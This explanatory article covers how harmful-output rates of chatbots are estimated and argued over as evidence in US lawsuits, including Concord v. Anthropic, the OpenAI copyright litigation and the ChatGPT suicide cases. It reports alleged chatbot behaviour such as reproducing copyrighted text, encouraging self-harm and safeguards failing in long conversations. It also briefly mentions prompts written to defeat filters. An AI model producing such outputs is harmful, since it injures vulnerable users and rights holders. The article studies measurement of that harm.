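# Estimating rates of rare harmful AI outputs as evidence in court

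## What a harmful-output rate is and how courts come to need one

A harmful-output rate is how often an AI system, usually a chatbot, produces responses that meet a stated definition of legal harm. The harm might be a passage copied from a newspaper, encouragement of self-harm, or a sexual image of a real person. One bad response attached to a lawsuit proves that the system can produce it, but a judge can't tell from it whether this happens once a year or a thousand times a day. Nobody can read every conversation a popular chatbot holds, so someone has to estimate the rate.

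These estimates are easy to misread because, with enough use, even a very small rate can mean a very large number of events. By mid-2025 people were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* now puts the users of its models at over a billion a week. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that its expert witness searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for articles belonging to news organisations that are suing the company, and found 24 instances of word-for-word copying, or 0.00012%. The company argues from this figure that such copying is extremely rare. But OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations, according to National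 Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). If the expert's rate held across just ten billion of them, ChatGPT would have copied from those articles about 12,000 times, a count that a plaintiff will naturally quote instead of the defendant's percentage.

### Counting pairs, conversations and users

Suppose a small company keeps one week of its chatbot's records. In that week, 100 users held 400 conversations containing 2,000 prompt-output pairs, each consisting of one user message and the model's reply. A music publisher complains that the chatbot gives users the publisher's lyrics. Both sides agree that a reply is a harmful output if it reproduces at least four consecutive lines of one of the publisher's songs. Someone reads all 2,000 replies and finds eight harmful outputs.

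Those eight replies are the numerator. The denominator is the number of cases in which a harmful output could have occurred, here 2,000 pairs, so the prevalence is 8/2,000, or 0.4%. Four of the eight replies are in one conversation, because the user kept asking for the next verse, and the other four are each in a separate conversation, so five conversations were affected. Two of those five belong to the same person, so four users were affected.

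| Unit | Numerator | Denominator | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-output pair | 8 | 2,000 | 0.4% |
| Conversation | 5 | 400 | 1.25% |
| User | 4 | 100 | 4% |

All three percentages are correct, though the largest is ten times the smallest. Which one to use depends on what the plaintiff says went wrong. A copyright owner who objects to each copy will want pairs counted, while someone alleging that a chatbot endangers people will want affected users counted. A per-user rate also needs a time period. The 4% covers one week, and if the company followed the same 100 users for a year, the share who had ever received copied lyrics could rise but not fall.

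Real figures from OpenAI show the same effect. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, the first figure amounts to about 560,000 people each week. The two rates also give a rough idea of how flagged messages cluster among users. The United Nations University figures, 2.5 billion messages a day from some 700 million weekly users, work out at about 25 messages per user per week. If each flagged user had sent just one flagged message, the message rate would have been near 0.003%, so they must have sent several on average. These rates measure distress among users rather than harmful outputs,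 and a user in distress may well get a good answer.

The choice of unit also matters in the copyright figures. OpenAI's rate of 0.00012% is 24 instances divided by 20 million conversations. Each conversation contains several pairs, as OpenAI (2025) pointed out in an earlier filing, so the same 24 instances would give a lower rate per pair. OpenAI also reports rates from the news organisations' own experts, the lowest being 0.000002% for The Intercept. That rate can't be based on 20 million conversations, because even one instance would give 0.000005%. Unless a decimal point was misplaced, the expert divided by a larger number of units, probably pairs, and the result isn't comparable with OpenAI's 0.00012% until it is converted.

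### What a sample adds

In a real dispute no one has read all the records, so the numerator is unknown. The usual remedy is a random sample, in which every record has the same chance of being picked. Suppose eight of the 2,000 pairs contain harmful replies and an investigator draws 200 pairs. Such a sample contains 0.8 harmful replies on average, and about 43% of such samples contain none, which would make the investigator's best estimate zero.

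Suppose the sample of 200 contains one harmful reply. The estimated prevalence is then 0.5%. A statistician would report a confidence interval with it, which is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, commonly 95%. Here, a standard method gives a range from about 0.01% to 2.8%, or from one to about 55 harmful replies in the company's records. That range includes the true figure of eight, but also figures that would lead to very different lawsuits.

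The interval accounts only for chance in which conversations were sampled. If the investigator failed to recognise some copied lyrics, or the company had deleted certain conversations before sampling began, the interval would be just as narrow but around the wrong rate.

### Two lawsuits

Two US copyright cases have applied these ideas on a large scale. In the first, music publishers including Universal Music Group, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, in October 2023. The publishers accuse Anthropic of copying the lyrics of 499 songs, first as training material and then in Claude's replies, in Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic answers that training on lyrics is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, and that users cause any lyrics to appear, according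 to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Judge Eumi Lee is hearing the case in San Jose, California. The case is separate from a later suit by music publishers, as Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* explains. The later suit appears to be the one in which a judge dismissed claims over more than 20,000 songs in early November 2026, with permission to amend, as reported in Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

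The second case combines many suits. The Authors Guild, an advocacy organisation for writers, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 the federal courts combined a dozen similar cases before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The writers say that the two companies pirated their books and copied them to train models (Authors Guild, 2026). The news organisations, which include the Times, Ziff Davis and The Intercept, also complain about outputs. They allege that ChatGPT regurgitates their articles, meaning that it reproduces text from its training word for word or nearly so, and that it draws visitors away from their sites. OpenAI and Microsoft say that training is fair use, and OpenAI says that any regurgitation is minute.

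### From complaint to finding of fact

A US civil lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out the alleged facts and the laws they break. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss it. The judge then assumes the alleged facts are true and considers only whether they would amount to a violation, so nobody needs a rate yet. A claim by authors over ChatGPT's outputs survived such a motion, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). Music publishers had more trouble with their claim that Anthropic contributed to copying by its users. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that Judge Lee found it insufficient to allege that unidentified users "might" ask Claude for lyrics, and that the publishers appeared to acknowledge at the hearing that they or their investigators had written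 at least some of the example prompts. Lee later allowed key parts of the case to proceed, but the early ruling shows why plaintiffs sought records of what real users do.

They get such records through discovery, the pre-trial stage in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. In May 2024 the news organisations asked OpenAI for chat logs related to their content, including user queries paired with the responses. OpenAI replied that it stores old conversations in a compressed form that it can't easily search, and the two sides agreed on a sample. Anthropic produced five million prompts and replies in its case, and OpenAI eventually produced 20 million conversations.

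Each side hires an expert to estimate the rate from the sampled logs and explain the method and result in a written report. The other side's lawyers then question that expert under oath. They can also ask the judge to exclude the report, arguing that the method is too unreliable to put before a jury. If the judge agrees, the estimate can't be used in the case, even if it is correct.

A party may next move for summary judgment, asking the judge to decide a claim without a trial on the ground that the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. Both cases have reached this stage. The publishers filed their motion in March 2026, and Anthropic filed its own in April. Lee heard arguments on 21 October but did not rule, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). The parties in the New York litigation filed on 4 September.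 Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) describes a later trial as possible, and in mid-November Hendrix still described Stein's decision as pending.

The California hearings show that a case can get far before anyone has settled which outputs belong in the numerator of a harmful-output rate. The publishers' motion separates lyrics that Claude gives on direct request, lyrics it gives in response to other kinds of prompt, and "new" lyrics it generates from existing songs. EconoTimes reported that the publishers' lawyer told Lee that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics over six months. That figure has no denominator, and it counts requests, whereas a harmful-output rate would count replies. At another hearing, Lee complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get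 An Answer'*.

A claim that survives summary judgment goes to trial, where a jury, or a judge sitting without one, hears the evidence and makes findings of fact, which are decisions about what happened. A court could find, for example, that ChatGPT copied an article in roughly one conversation in a million. Whether copying at that rate is lawful is a question of law, which appeal courts review much more freely than findings of fact. Neither of the two cases has gone to trial, so every rate in them is still one party's evidence. This includes the low figures OpenAI attributes to its opponents' experts, which come from OpenAI's own brief.

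### Why copyright came first, and what carries over

Copyright cases produced the first large samples of chat logs partly because the logs themselves record the alleged wrong. If a reply reproduces an article, the log contains the copy. Examples that plaintiffs generate are easier to attack. OpenAI accuses the Times of manipulating prompts to "manufacture" regurgitation, and only ordinary users' conversations can show how often regurgitation happens in normal use.

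OpenAI's own defence also helped the plaintiffs get the logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the New York litigation, found conversations relevant to the plaintiffs' claims where they contain copied text, and relevant to OpenAI's defences where they show other uses of ChatGPT. Stein upheld the order in January 2026, reasoning that even logs with no copying may bear on fair use. The plaintiffs therefore got the denominator of the rate as well as the numerator. A court would have less reason to order this if the defendant did not argue from what most users do.

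The same sampling arithmetic applies to other harms, but the harmful outputs are harder to identify. Software can compare a reply with a known article, whereas no reference text exists for encouragement of self-harm, and the people who must judge it disagree. Clinicians who rated model responses on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide for OpenAI agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. With that much disagreement, the choice of rater could change an estimate more than sampling error does. Automated detection also has trouble with rare events. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

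Published safety figures do not provide a harmful-output rate. OpenAI scored a new version of its GPT-5 model as 91% compliant with its standards on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and separately estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Multiplying the remaining 9% by the 0.05% would not give a meaningful harmful-output rate. OpenAI picked the test conversations because they were likely to draw out bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

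## Which legal questions depend on a rate and how sure a court must be

A plaintiff who holds a log of the harmful reply may not need a rate. If ChatGPT reproduced a newspaper's article and no defence applies, that one copy infringes the copyright, however many other conversations contained no copying. An injured user is in a similar position. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 in April 2025, have his conversations with ChatGPT. Their lawsuit, Raine v. OpenAI, depends mainly on what the chatbot told him and whether it contributed to his death.

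Other claims and defences need at least a rough estimate of frequency. A regulator who calls a product defective has to show that it fails often enough to matter, and a company that argues its tool is mostly used lawfully has to show how people use it. US law rarely sets the required frequency as a percentage. Judges use words such as "significant" and "substantial", and the parties argue about which numbers qualify.

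### How many failures make a defect

In the early 1960s General Motors (GM) fitted about 810,000 wheels of one design to about 200,000 pickup trucks, and some of the wheels broke in use. A 1966 federal law required vehicle makers to tell owners about safety defects, and the government sued GM for not doing so. It filed sworn statements from 160 owners who reported 436 failures. A statistician projected that contacting every owner whose complaint the government knew of would have raised the total to 1,503. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975) that a part is defective if it suffers "a significant number of failures in normal operation".

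The judges wrote in a footnote that "significant" means more than a trivial number. Whether a number qualifies depends on the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts and how important the part is to safety. They added that the failures need not be a substantial percentage of the parts produced, and normally won't be. The court found the government's showing clearly sufficient on this point, although even 1,503 failures would be only 0.19% of the wheels. The true failure rate was probably higher, because the statistician projected only to owners who had complained.

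The harder dispute was over which failures to count. The government wanted to count every failure, whatever the cause, while GM wanted to count only those on trucks loaded within the limits in the owner's manual. The court rejected both positions. It included failures under misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as moderate overloading, but allowed GM to defend itself by proving gross abuse. More than 100 of the 160 owners had mounted campers on their trucks, and some had carried loads far above the limit, so the judges sent the case back for the lower court to settle the facts.

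This law covers motor vehicles and, as the court noted, supplements ordinary product liability law, so it doesn't bind a judge in a chatbot case. But chatbot makers object much as GM did when they say that plaintiffs manipulated prompts to get a bad reply. On the court's reasoning, rewording a refused request or talking to a chatbot for hours would count as normal operation, because many people do these things. Spending days writing prompts to defeat the safeguards might not. An expert who excludes such conversations from the numerator of a rate must also exclude them from the denominator.

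The same court was less receptive when the failures themselves were in doubt. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the government argued that certain cars skidded because their rear brakes locked too early, and it lost. Cars skid for many reasons, and the judges called this circumstantial evidence "starkly different" from a record full of broken wheels. An AI reply that reproduces an article is like a broken wheel, because anyone can compare it with the original. A user's breakdown after months of conversation is more like a skid, because it could have many causes.

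### Other legal questions and what they count

| Legal question | What to count | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| Is the product defective? | Failures in normal use, including foreseeable misuse | All such use |
| Was a safety claim deceptive? | Consumers whom the claim misled | Consumers who met the claim |
| Does the tool have substantial non-infringing uses? | Lawful uses | All uses |
| Does copying harm the market? | Lost sales and licences | The market for the copied work |
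| How large is the penalty? | Violations | Nothing, since the total matters |
| Does a safeguard work? | Harmful outputs with and without it | Conversations in which it should act |

Deception cases can involve both the share of consumers misled and the rate of harmful outputs. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly accusing it of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, a practice is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. State laws vary, but many use a similar idea. In a 1973 case about tyre advertisements, a federal appeals court indicated that misleading 15% of buyers, or even 10%, could be enough. That share can be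 measured with a consumer survey but not with chat logs, which become relevant when the parties dispute whether the safety claim was true. The states emphasise claims that OpenAI made to parents, so the most useful rate of harmful outputs would be the rate among teenagers.

The doctrine of substantial non-infringing use comes from a 1984 Supreme Court case about Sony's video recorders. The Court held that Sony was not liable for its customers' copying, because the machines were capable of substantial lawful use. The lawful share can be small. In a 2005 case about the file-sharing company Grokster, Justice Stephen Breyer thought it enough that about 10% of the files appeared lawful to share, and he compared this with about 9% of recordings in the Sony case. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg disagreed, and the Court decided the case on another ground. A general-purpose chatbot would meet the standard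 at either figure, so a precise estimate of regurgitation adds little here. The main dispute is whether the doctrine applies at all, since it protects the supplier of a tool that other people use to copy, and the music publishers accuse Anthropic of copying too.

Market harm is one of the four factors that judges weigh when deciding whether copying is fair use, and a rate per conversation measures it poorly. Suppose a chatbot reproduces a publisher's articles 12,000 times a year. A newspaper with millions of readers might not notice, but a small archive that sells 20,000 articles a year could lose much of its business, even though the rate per conversation would be the same for both. In a 1994 case about a song parody, the Supreme Court also told judges to consider what would happen if the same kind of copying became widespread, so a low rate at one company doesn't rule out market harm.

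Penalties usually depend on the total number of violations. The vehicle safety law in the GM case allowed up to $1,000 per violation but capped the penalty for a related series at $400,000, so at the maximum rate, violations beyond the 400th did not raise the penalty. Where a law has no such cap, multiplying an estimated rate by billions of conversations can turn a small error in the rate into a large error in the penalty.

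To show that a safeguard works, a company has to compare two rates. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model on deliberately difficult prompts. On prompts about self-harm instructions, the share of replies with disallowed content fell from 19.5% to 11%, a reduction of 44%. For real conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI estimated a 65% fall in replies that did not fully meet its standards. The two reductions differ partly because the conversations and grading standards differ. A court cannot learn from either reduction how often the newer model still fails real users. A 65% reduction could take the failure rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%.

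### Narrowing the denominator

Suppose a chatbot holds ten million conversations in a month. In 5,000 of them a user discloses suicidal intent, and in 100 of those the chatbot replies with encouragement. Both parties can truthfully cite a rate of harmful replies, but the defendant's would be 0.001% of all conversations and the plaintiff's would be 2% of those in which a user disclosed suicidal intent.

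If students then start using the chatbot for homework and the number of conversations doubles, the defendant's rate falls to 0.0005%. The plaintiff's rate stays at 2%, and people in crisis are no safer. A claim that the company failed to protect suicidal users is about those users, so the narrower denominator fits it better. The GM judges reasoned similarly when they noted that the same part could be defective in police cars but not in family cars, because people drive the two so differently.

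In copyright cases the gap can be just as wide. The small company in the earlier example found copied lyrics in five of its 400 conversations, or 1.25%. If users asked for lyrics in only ten conversations, and those ten included all five, the chatbot supplied copied lyrics in half of the conversations where users asked for them. This 50% rate better measures whether the company's filter works. But if the company argues fair use, it has a reason to present all 400 conversations as evidence, since the other 390 show what else people use the chatbot for.

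A plaintiff can narrow the denominator too far. Counting only conversations in which the user asked for a song, was refused and asked again might give a rate close to 100%, but only for a tiny group chosen because its users were already pushing against the filter. A denominator based on requests can also leave out some of the harm. Charbel Habib, who is suing OpenAI over the suicide of his 15-year-old son, Mathias, alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). An expert who counted only conversations in which a user had already disclosed suicidal thoughts would miss any earlier influence of that kind.

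The rate can also depend on conversation length. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations, and gives the example of a model that first points a user to a suicide hotline but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks its rules. An average over mostly short conversations would hide this. It is safest for each expert to derive the denominator from the wording of the legal claim and write it down before counting anything. An expert who tries several denominators and reports the most helpful one is likely to be questioned about that choice.

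### Why 95% confidence is not the standard of proof

In most US civil cases, the plaintiff must prove each disputed fact by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. Experts usually report 95% confidence intervals. *Apples and Oranges*, a 1987 article by the legal scholar David Kaye, explains that confidence levels and the burden of proof measure different things. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that an expert who reaches 95% has far exceeded the 50% the law requires, or that one who falls short of 95% has proved nothing.

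A 95% confidence interval comes from a sampling method whose intervals contain the true rate 95% of the time. The standard of proof is instead how convinced the judge or jury must be after hearing all the evidence, including evidence about mislabelled replies, deleted conversations and the expert's honesty. They may not be persuaded by even a narrow interval if the rate was badly measured.

Suppose a court decides that a chatbot is defective if it gives a harmful reply in more than 1% of conversations in which a user discloses suicidal intent. No US court has set such a threshold, but a round number keeps the example simple. An expert draws a random sample of 1,000 such conversations and reads them all. The table gives three possible results, with intervals from a standard method.

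| Harmful conversations in the sample | Estimated rate | 95% confidence interval | Position of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.06% to 0.9% | Entirely below 1% |
| 14 | 1.4% | 0.8% to 2.3% | On both sides of 1% |
| 25 | 2.5% | 1.6% to 3.7% | Entirely above 1% |

If the sample contains 25 harmful conversations, the plaintiff will point out that even the lower bound of the interval is above the 1% threshold, which makes sampling chance a weak defense. If it contains only three, the defendant will argue that even the upper bound is below the threshold.

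With 14 harmful conversations in the sample, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.8% to 2.3%. The defendant will cite the low end and the plaintiff the high end. The plaintiff has the burden of proof and would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced, but here it favors the plaintiff. If every possible rate seemed equally plausible before the sample, the probability that the true rate exceeds 1% is now about 92%. On that assumption, the plaintiff has comfortably met the preponderance standard, even though the interval includes rates below the 1% threshold. If the expert had found nine harmful conversations, the probability would be about 46%, and the plaintiff would narrowly fail.

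A confidence interval doesn't by itself give the probability that the rate is above 1%. An expert who offers such a probability has to defend an assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand. If good earlier evidence suggested a rate near 0.1%, the same 14 conversations would be less convincing, and the judge might wonder whether something had gone wrong with the sample.

A court could avoid this difficulty by requiring the whole 95% interval to lie above the threshold, but it would then reject many valid claims. If the true rate were 1.4%, a plaintiff with a sample of 1,000 would have a valid claim but meet that requirement only about 17% of the time. A larger sample would help, and the size needed depends on how rare the harm is.

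Investors accused Matrixx, the maker of a cold remedy called Zicam, of hiding reports that users had lost their sense of smell. Matrixx argued that reports too few to be statistically significant could not matter to investors. In 2011 the Supreme Court unanimously refused to adopt that rule, noting that doctors and regulators often act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance. The Court also said that the mere existence of such reports does not make them important to investors, and that their source, content and context matter.

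How the interval affects a case also depends on which side has the burden of proof. Under the GM ruling, the government must prove that there were a significant number of failures, while the manufacturer must prove gross abuse. In California, under the state Supreme Court's 1978 decision in Barker v. Lull Engineering, a plaintiff can show that a product's design caused an injury and leave the maker to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If a maker has to prove that its harmful-output rate is low, a wide interval hurts the maker. California plaintiffs who want punitive damages must meet a higher standard, proving malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, so a judge could reasonably want more certainty about the rate too.

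### Bare statistical evidence

Even a precisely known rate may not prove what happened to one person. One night in 1941, an oncoming bus forced Betty Smith to drive into a parked car in Winthrop, Massachusetts. She couldn't identify the bus, but she sued Rapid Transit because it was the only company licensed to run a bus line on that street. The state's highest court ruled against her in Smith v. Rapid Transit (1945). It said the bus could have been a private or chartered one, and held that it was not enough for the odds mathematically to favour her account.

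Legal scholars later made the problem more precise by adding numbers. In the best-known version, a blue bus injures someone, and the only evidence of its ownership is that the defendant runs 80% of the blue buses in town. In another, proposed by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen in 1977, a thousand people attend a rodeo but only 499 have paid. The organiser kept no record of who paid, and sues one spectator at random for the price of admission. The probability that this person sneaked in is 50.1%, so on a purely numerical reading of the preponderance standard, the organiser wins. The organiser could win against all thousand spectators in the same way, including the 499 who had paid.

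Most people find these results unfair, but they disagree about why. Kaye replied in 1979 that missing evidence is informative. If the organiser could easily have produced a ticket stub or a witness and didn't, the probability of gatecrashing may drop below one half. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that good evidence must be causally connected to the event. A witness says "blue bus" because a blue bus was there, whereas the company's 80% share of the traffic would be the same whichever bus hit the victim. Defenders of statistical evidence point out that witnesses are often wrong, and that a court that ignores an 80% probability will make more mistakes than one that follows it.

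Kaye's reply has the most practical importance in chatbot cases. Suppose a man says a chatbot encouraged him to hurt himself. He offers no record of the conversation, but his lawyer shows that the chatbot gives harmful replies in 60% of such conversations. A judge will ask where the log is. The 60% deserves more weight if the man deleted the log and the company could not recover it than if he still has it and chose not to produce it. The plaintiff's problem is usually worse at realistic rates. If only 2% of such conversations contain a harmful reply, the rate alone suggests that his probably didn't.

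Courts have sometimes accepted statistical evidence from plaintiffs who could not have better evidence. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), the California Supreme Court heard the case of a woman whose mother had taken the drug DES during pregnancy. She couldn't tell which of its many manufacturers had supplied her mother, so the court allowed her to recover from several of them in proportion to their market shares. Each company would then pay roughly for the harm it had caused overall, which avoids the unfairness of making all 1,000 spectators pay. But she still had to show that the drug had injured her, which market shares couldn't establish.

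The objection is much weaker when the disputed fact is about a population. In the GM case, the government had to prove a significant number of wheel failures, and a count is direct evidence of that. It did not have to prove that a particular owner's wheel would break. In Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo (2016), the Supreme Court considered the separate question of whether a sample can also prove the claims of many individuals at once.

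### What a rate adds to an injury suit

Most of the suits that accuse ChatGPT of contributing to suicide or other self-harm are now before one California judge. An order of 3 February in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinated Raine with 11 other cases, over the objection of Adam's father, Matthew, and paused them until a judge took charge. In July, Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that plaintiffs' lawyers expected the group to grow from about two dozen suits to 50 or more. Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal reported that there were 33 suits by 1 December.

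Garcia v. Character Technologies ended sooner, when the parties agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused a boy's death. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbots in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed, and treated the app as a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen the case. The filings contain no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026).

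Whether a chatbot is a product is still disputed in California, where OpenAI says that ChatGPT is a service and therefore not subject to strict product liability. If Schulman agrees with the families, a harmful-output rate could help prove a defect. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). A jury can judge that largely from Adam's conversations. Numbers are more useful under California's alternative test, which weighs a design's risks against its benefits. The factors under Barker include how likely the danger was and whether a safer design was feasible. A family could use the rate among suicidal users as evidence of the likelihood, and a comparison between model versions as evidence of a safer design, provided that the safer version was feasible at the time.

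A rate can also help show what the company knew. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The figure counts people at risk rather than harmful replies, but the company would find it hard to say afterwards that it had not foreseen such conversations. OpenAI published the estimate six months after Adam Raine died and six months before Mathias Habib did, so it is better evidence of knowledge in the Habib case. To show knowledge, the Raines would need internal measurements or warnings from before April 2025.

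Copyright plaintiffs have already used a company's monitoring in this way. The music publishers alleged that Anthropic's safeguards analysed prompts and replies and alerted it when Claude gave out their lyrics. Loeb & Loeb report that Judge Lee found it plausible, on those allegations, that Anthropic had actual knowledge of specific infringements. An estimated rate would have been weaker evidence of such knowledge, because a company can know that roughly one conversation in a million contains copied text without knowing which conversations contain it or whose text it is.

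A harmful-output rate helps least in proving causation. In cases about toxic substances, some US courts accept population data as proof that a product caused an individual's illness if people exposed to it fell ill at more than twice the normal rate. These courts reason that more than half of the illnesses among exposed people would then not have happened without the product. To use this method in a suicide case, a plaintiff would need suicide rates among similar people who did and did not receive harmful replies. The rate of harmful replies can't replace that comparison, because it could be high even if the replies had changed nobody's behaviour.

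The lawsuits over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, show how specific the causal question can be. A state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and a federal case whether it contributed to his suicide. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the federal case because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in it (Daily Journal, 2026). An expert could present the same estimate of ChatGPT's harmful-output rate in both courts, but each jury would still have to decide from Soelberg's own conversations and history what led him to act.

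## How many conversations must be sampled

A sample of 1,000 conversations was informative in the earlier example because the harm occurred in roughly one conversation in 100. If it occurred once in a million conversations, 99.9% of samples that size would contain no harmful reply. The sample size needed therefore depends on how rare the harm is and how precisely the court needs to know its rate. In the music publishers' case against Anthropic, both sides used the same assumed rate and confidence level, but one proposed a sample of 1 million records and the other 24.5 million.

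### The formula

Let p be the expected prevalence and n the number of records an expert draws at random. The estimated rate will vary from one sample to the next. Statisticians measure this variation with the standard deviation, which here is √(p(1−p)/n). About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard deviations of the true rate, so the margin of error is

Z × √(p(1−p)/n)

where Z, the Z-score, is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

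With rare events it helps to express this margin as a fraction of the rate. A margin of 0.1 percentage points is excellent if the rate is 5% and useless if the rate is 0.006%. Dividing by p gives the relative margin of error, E, and solving for n gives the formula used in Concord v. Anthropic:

n = Z²(1−p) / (pE²)

When p is tiny, 1−p is close to 1, and the product np is the expected number of events in the sample. E is therefore roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of events. An expert who finds 100 events has a margin of about 20%, whether those events came from 10,000 records or 10 billion.

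| Relative margin of error | Events needed | Records needed if p is 0.006% | Records needed if p is 0.0006% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 61 | 1.02 million | 10.2 million |
| 20% | 96 | 1.6 million | 16 million |
| 11.3% | 301 | 5 million | 50 million |
| 10% | 384 | 6.4 million | 64 million |
| 5% | 1,537 | 25.6 million | 256 million |

Halving the margin takes four times as many records, which is why small differences over precision became a large difference over sample size.

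### One million records or 24.5 million

The publishers wanted evidence of how people typically used Claude between September 2023 and March 2024. Searching every record from those six months was impractical, so in March 2025 Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen, who was handling discovery, told Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant" sample. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (2025) barred Anthropic from later arguing that the sample failed to represent the six months. The two sides still had to settle the sample's size.

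Chen (2025), a data scientist at Anthropic, pointed out in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal* that "statistical significance" normally describes the result of a test, not a sample. She took the judge to mean a sample large enough to estimate accurately how often users ask for lyrics. With a prevalence of 0.01% and a 25% margin of error, the formula gave 614,595 records. A 20% margin at the same prevalence gave 960,304, and a prevalence of 0.006% with a 25% margin gave 1,024,365. She proposed sampling 1 million records.

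Her arithmetic is correct, but her inputs are open to question. She wrote that the required sample size was consistently around 1 million, but that is true only for the combinations of margin and prevalence she chose. A 10% margin at the lower prevalence would have required a sample of 6.4 million. She also counted requests for lyrics rather than replies that reproduce them. If one request in ten led Claude to reproduce a song in the lawsuit, a million records would contain about 60 requests but only six harmful outputs.

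The publishers accepted the 0.006% prevalence for the sake of argument and asked for a 5% margin of error. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), they argued that no single prevalence could describe the many kinds of prompt at issue, and that a small sample would miss the rarest. As an example, they said an Anthropic founder had used Claude to search for their lyrics. Anthropic replied that the publishers had accused "countless users" of asking for lyrics but were now treating such requests as extremely rare.

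The publishers were right that prevalence varies by category. Their lawyer later cited nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics. Chen described the dataset as hundreds of millions of records, so the prevalence of this category alone would be at least 0.012%, twice the assumed rate. The example of the founder is a weaker argument for a large sample. In a dataset of 500 million records, a random sample of 24.5 million has about a 5% chance of including any particular record. A targeted search would work far better, and van Keulen had already ordered Anthropic to identify its own employees' accounts.

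Chen called a 25% margin of error widely accepted for very rare events and said statisticians consider it unethical to spend resources on needlessly large samples. The publishers called 25% the outer limit of standard practice. Concord Music Group (2025) added that an article Anthropic had cited in support of 25% gave a range of 10% to 50%.

At a hearing on 13 May, both experts compromised. The publishers' expert, Buchan, accepted margins of error from 5% to 25%, and Chen accepted 10% to 50%. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), Van Keulen chose about 11.3%, which was within the 10% to 25% range that both experts accepted. She ordered a sample of 5 million prompt-output pairs, half from before the lawsuit and half from after. She also struck the paragraph in which Chen defended the 25% margin, because it contained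 a false citation.

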